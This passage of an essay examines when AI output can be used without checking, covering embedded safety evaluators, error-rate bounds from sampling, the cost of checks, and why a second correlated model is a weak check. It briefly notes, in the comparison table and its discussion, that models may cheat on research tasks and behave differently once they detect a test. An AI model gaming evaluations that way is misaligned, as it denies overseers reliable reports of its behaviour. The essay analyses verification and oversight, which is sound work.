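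Evaluators who watched a model in training could see how its behaviour changed and what the developer did about it, which would address one weakness of evaluation before release. They could also ask for records that the company had not thought to offer. It is uncertain how much of this will reach the public, since Anthropic says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, the company plans to work with several evaluators and expects other developers to do the same in the long term. That would allow comparisons if the evaluators did not all depend on the same summaries from the company.

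Payment is the most obvious problem. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly for now, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier AI companies and accept no reward that depends on their findings. Accenture, which helps clients adopt AI, may find the first condition hard to meet. METR, which was discussing a role in the scheme, would use its own funds and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. But it has accepted free access to their models, and critics have questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

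## When output can be used without a separate check

Most people who rely on AI output cannot send an evaluator into the company that built the system, so they have to decide from public information whether to believe an output or check it first. The table applies the six conditions for using output without a separate check to each case, with a calibrated thermometer for comparison.

| Source | Error rate measured | Output follows the fact | Failures show | Stable | Not shaped by approval | Someone answerable |
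|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated thermometer | Yes | Yes | Large ones do | Until it drifts | Yes | Yes |
| Proof accepted by Lean | No, but experts can inspect the kernel | Yes, for the formal statement | Faulty steps do, a wrong statement does not | Yes | Yes | Authors, for the statement |
| Mammogram software | Yes, with a radiologist | Mostly | Missed cancers do not | Within one version | Yes | Yes, while a radiologist decides |
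| Horizon's accounts in court | No | Usually | No | No | Yes | Not in practice |
| AI summaries and references | For some older models | Often loses limits on a finding | Invented references do, overstatements do not | No | Doubtful | Whoever files or publishes them |
| Chatbot answers to lay users | Mainly on exam questions | Can change with the wording | Rarely | No | No | Unclear |
| AI reports on AI research and safety | Only where a benchmark exists | Not when the model cheats | Rarely | May differ outside tests | Doubtful | The developer |

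Lean proofs and mammogram software can be relied on most like a thermometer, because their results can be tested without trusting the system. Proofs are checked against logical rules, and mammogram readings can be compared with later diagnoses. Someone still has to read the Lean statement to confirm that it expresses the intended claim, and the evidence for mammogram software covers its use alongside a radiologist.

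The conditions are not equally important. A low error rate can make up for hidden failures. A hospital can tolerate missed cancers, for example, because it knows roughly how many to expect. Nothing makes up for an error rate that is high or can't be trusted, which is why the influence of approval on testers is so damaging.

Each of the other cases falls short mainly on a different condition. Horizon's failures stayed hidden, and in practice nobody had to answer for them. Overstated summaries are also hard to spot, and nobody has published a current error rate for them. Chatbots' error rates come mostly from exam questions and did not predict how well people did in conversation with them. The problem for safety reports is stability, because a model that detects a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

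### Where the comparison with the senses fails

If Burge is right, people may trust their eyes without a record of their accuracy because sight developed in conditions where it was mostly accurate. A language model has no such history. Sight also gets corrected constantly and without effort. A person who misjudges the height of a step finds out when her foot lands, but someone who reads an overstated summary may never find out. And eyes mislead people in much the same ways for a lifetime, so everyone learns that a straight stick looks bent in water. A developer, however, can replace a model before its users have learned what errors it tends to make.

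Like AI, thermometers need a track record, can be wrong without any sign, and are opaque to most users. These common complaints about AI therefore don't distinguish its output from instrument readings.

Unlike a thermometer, a chatbot answers questions on many subjects, and it uses the same confident prose for all of them. People may therefore trust it on contract law because it has a good record on temperature. Another difference is that its developer may have trained it on people's preferences.

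### How many checks support an error rate

Suppose a pharmacist compares 300 AI summaries of drug trials with the originals and finds no errors. The system's error rate may still be above zero. If it gets a share *p* of summaries wrong, the chance of 300 correct ones in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This is about 5 per cent when *p* is 1 per cent, and smaller when *p* is higher, so a system with an error rate above 1 per cent would rarely pass this check.

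More generally, if someone checks *n* representative outputs and finds no errors, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. This rule works for *n* above 30. The bound is about 1 per cent after 300 checks without an error, and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. A single error among the 300 summaries would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a complication they have never seen will not happen.

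The rule assumes that the pharmacist chose the summaries at random from those she will rely on, and that one error does not make another more likely. Three hundred sentences from one long summary would not meet the second assumption, because a single misreading could cause errors in dozens of them. The rule also assumes that she notices every error. If she misses a fifth of them, the bound rises from 1 to 1.25 per cent.

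When the developer releases a new version, her 300 checks were all made on the old one. They give her some reason for optimism, since successive versions are often alike, but 3/*n* no longer applies, and LLaMA's summaries became more overgeneralised from one version to the next. Nor does 3/*n* apply to a new task. If she has checked only summaries of trials that compare a drug with a placebo, she knows little about how the system handles a study with no comparison group. She can reduce the work of retesting by keeping the 300 originals, with notes on what a correct summary must include, and running each new version on them. She should keep this set private, because a developer might otherwise train on it.

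A firm that uses one version of an AI system to produce hundreds of similar briefs can estimate how often they contain a given type of error. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's court rules on AI, objects that statistical methods do not apply to generated documents. Lawyers who use software to sort a fixed set of documents can sample the set and estimate how many relevant ones the software missed. A generated brief, however, is a single piece of writing, and finding it sound does not show that the next one will be. That is a fair warning to a lawyer who tests only one brief, but it does not rule out estimating an error rate across many. Williams also calls for failure rates for each task, which someone would have to estimate in this way.

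### When a check is worth its cost

How low the error rate has to be depends on what an error costs. A check pays when

error probability × loss from an error × chance that the check detects it > cost of the check.

Suppose a wrong output would cause a $10,000 loss, and a $50 check detects 80 per cent of errors. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the check prevents an average loss of 0.02 × $10,000 × 0.8 = $160, which is more than it costs. At 0.2 per cent, it prevents an average loss of only $16, so using the output unchecked costs less.

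The break-even error rate is 0.625 per cent. By the 3/*n* rule, a firm would need about 480 checks without an error, costing $24,000, before it could stop checking with reasonable confidence. A firm that handles only 400 such outputs before the next version arrives cannot reach that number, so it should keep checking all of them unless it can rely on someone else's record of checks.

Factories have long faced this choice with parts from suppliers. Baudin (2017) describes a threshold, proposed by the statistician W. Edwards Deming in 1986, at which a factory should switch from inspecting nothing to inspecting everything. If the defect rate is known and steady, inspecting only some of the parts is never the cheapest policy. Sampling is worthwhile when the rate can change without anyone noticing, as it normally can with AI systems.

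In the simple formula, detecting an error avoids the whole loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a fuller model in which the worker must redo the task and may also get it wrong. If redoing it costs $1,000 and succeeds nine times in ten, catching an error is worth $8,000 instead of $10,000. At a 2 per cent error rate, the check then prevents $128 of loss, so it is still worth doing.

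Huang and colleagues' main result is that a better model can let more errors through when the person checking its output bears only part of the loss. Suppose an error costs the firm $10,000 but costs the employee who should have caught it only $2,000, in lost bonus and embarrassment. Checking takes $50 worth of her effort and catches 80 per cent of errors. If the model errs 4 per cent of the time, checking saves her $64 on average, so she checks, and 0.8 per cent of outputs go out wrong. If the firm buys a better model that errs 2 per cent of the time, checking saves her only $32, so she stops, and 2 per cent go out wrong. Errors reaching clients more than double, even though she isn't lazy and hasn't misjudged the model. Huang and colleagues derive such increases mathematically, and have not shown how common they are in real offices. A firm can guard against them by paying for the time that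 checking takes.

### Why a second model is a weak check

Asking another AI system costs far less than $50. Suppose two models each get 5 per cent of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of questions. If the second model is also wrong on 60 per cent of the questions that the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 3 per cent. On yes-or-no questions, their agreement would then reduce the chance of error only from 5 per cent to about 3 per cent.

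Several teams have measured how often models make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. This figure counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it measures something different from the 60 per cent in the example. It shows that models often share a misconception, and the overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

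*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often AI models err together. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses in 400 pairs where the right choice was known. The models were right about 92 per cent of the time. When one erred, another erred on the same pair 64 per cent of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Some pairs are hard for all strong models, which explains part of the overlap but not all of it.

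Adding more models helps less when the models tend to err on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no tendency to err together and 1 means that they always do. By a standard formula, *k* votes with an average correlation of *r* are equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes. For the nine models, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes.

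When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas equally accurate independent voters would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. The models' answers were judged against the majority view of 100 people, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of the "errors" may have been reasonable readings. Still, other subjects show a similar pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of fifteen models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the fifteen had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

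A second model can still be worth using. If 0.2 per cent of the first model's outputs contain an error, each error loses $10,000, and the second model catches 40 per cent of them, it prevents an average loss of $8 per output and may cost only a few cents to run. However, its agreement with the first model does not justify skipping a better check.

Choosing a less similar model may help. Hossain and colleagues found that strong models shared far fewer errors with small, openly available models than with each other. But a vote that included the small models was slightly less accurate on the 400 pairs than a vote of the three strong ones, because the small models made so many errors of their own. So a weak model's disagreement may be more useful as a reason to recheck the answer than as a vote.

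### Dividing up the checks

Suppose a firm receives 1,000 AI summaries a month, and about 2 per cent contain an error. In 50 of the summaries, an error could cost $10,000 each time. In the other 950, each error would cost $200. Checking all 1,000 at $50 each would cost $50,000. The firm could instead check the 50 important summaries and a random 30 of the rest for $4,000. Checking the remaining 920 would cost another $46,000 and prevent about $3,700 of loss.

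Unlike the 50, the random 30 are checked to see whether the error rate is rising. Catching the errors in them would not by itself justify the work. At a true rate of 2 per cent, the firm should expect an error in this sample about every other month, so four in one month would be a reason to stop and investigate. The 30 have to be chosen at random, because a firm that checks only what looks odd will underestimate its error rate.

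Williams distinguishes errors in the text, such as a misquoted judgment, from omissions, such as a binding decision that the brief never mentions. Nothing in the brief points to an omission, so finding one means doing the research again. In terms of the formula, a careful reading has almost no chance of detecting an omission, so it is hardly worth doing for that purpose, however large the loss. To learn how often important things are missing, a firm can have someone redo a few tasks from scratch without seeing the AI version. If omissions are too common, the firm can have people do the research and use AI for work that is easier to verify.

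The best checks use a different method from the one that produced the output, as a biopsy does when it follows a mammogram. They can be simple. A reader can open the source of a summary, and an engineer can multiply two numbers from a strength table. Formal verification is harder to extend to law because legal questions often have several defensible answers, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) acknowledges in proposing it.

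Giving the same model a different task can also expose errors. In *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), a model confidently answered tax problems that contained contradictory facts, but reported the contradiction when asked to check those facts. A second task can catch this kind of slip, but is less likely to help when the model has the law wrong, since the same misconception would affect both tasks.

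Disagreement between models can show where to spend money on better evidence, because one more piece of evidence can change the result of a close vote. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) examines outside checks on questions where the models' votes are close, and mentions an earlier system that ran a logic program whenever five models split three to two. But checking only close votes misses errors in unanimous answers, about a tenth of which were wrong in Kohli's test, so the random sample has to include some of those too.

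A record of these checks prevents people from repeating them or assuming that someone else has done them. It should include the version, the task, who checked which outputs, what they checked them against, and how many errors they found. "Reviewed by J. Smith" is not enough, because a reader cannot tell whether Smith opened the sources or glanced at the formatting. Williams describes a law firm where a lawyer filed invented material even though the firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. The policy did not specify how much checking that tool and task needed.

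### Whether checking cancels the benefit

A common objection is that people who must check AI output might as well do the work themselves. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues this about lawyers, whose duties to the court oblige them to verify what they file. He says that the more work AI saves them, the more they have to check, so the net value is often negligible. He calls this claim a hypothesis in University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply from legal practice, objects that he offers no new evidence and that lawyers use AI for particular parts of a case, some of which benefit more than others.

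Checking everything can still save time if checking is quicker than doing the work. If a translation takes five hours to write and two to compare with the original, a translator who checks every line of an AI draft saves about three hours, less the time she spends on corrections. Lean may take minutes to check a proof that took months to find. Yuvaraj is right about tasks where checking means redoing the work, as it does for omissions in legal research. For those tasks, a firm saves time only if errors would do little harm or the version of the tool it uses already has a good record on the task. The American Bar Association accepts the second reason for checking less. According to Williams, its 2024 ethics opinion lets lawyers verify less when earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on a tool.

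More worryingly, people may stop checking even when they should continue. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of producing output is falling much faster than the cost of verifying it, which pressures firms to use unverified output. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still check AI-generated briefs because court penalties make it more expensive not to. The number of invented cases in court filings suggests that these penalties only partly work, and most AI users face none.

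Sharing the record would lower the cost of checking for everyone. A small legal aid office cannot afford 3,000 checks at $50 each, and Williams thinks it unreasonable to expect such offices to measure error rates at all. If a testing laboratory ran the checks once for each version and 10,000 offices split the $150,000 bill, each would pay $15 per version. An office would still need to check a sample of its own output, because its clients' cases may differ from those the laboratory used.
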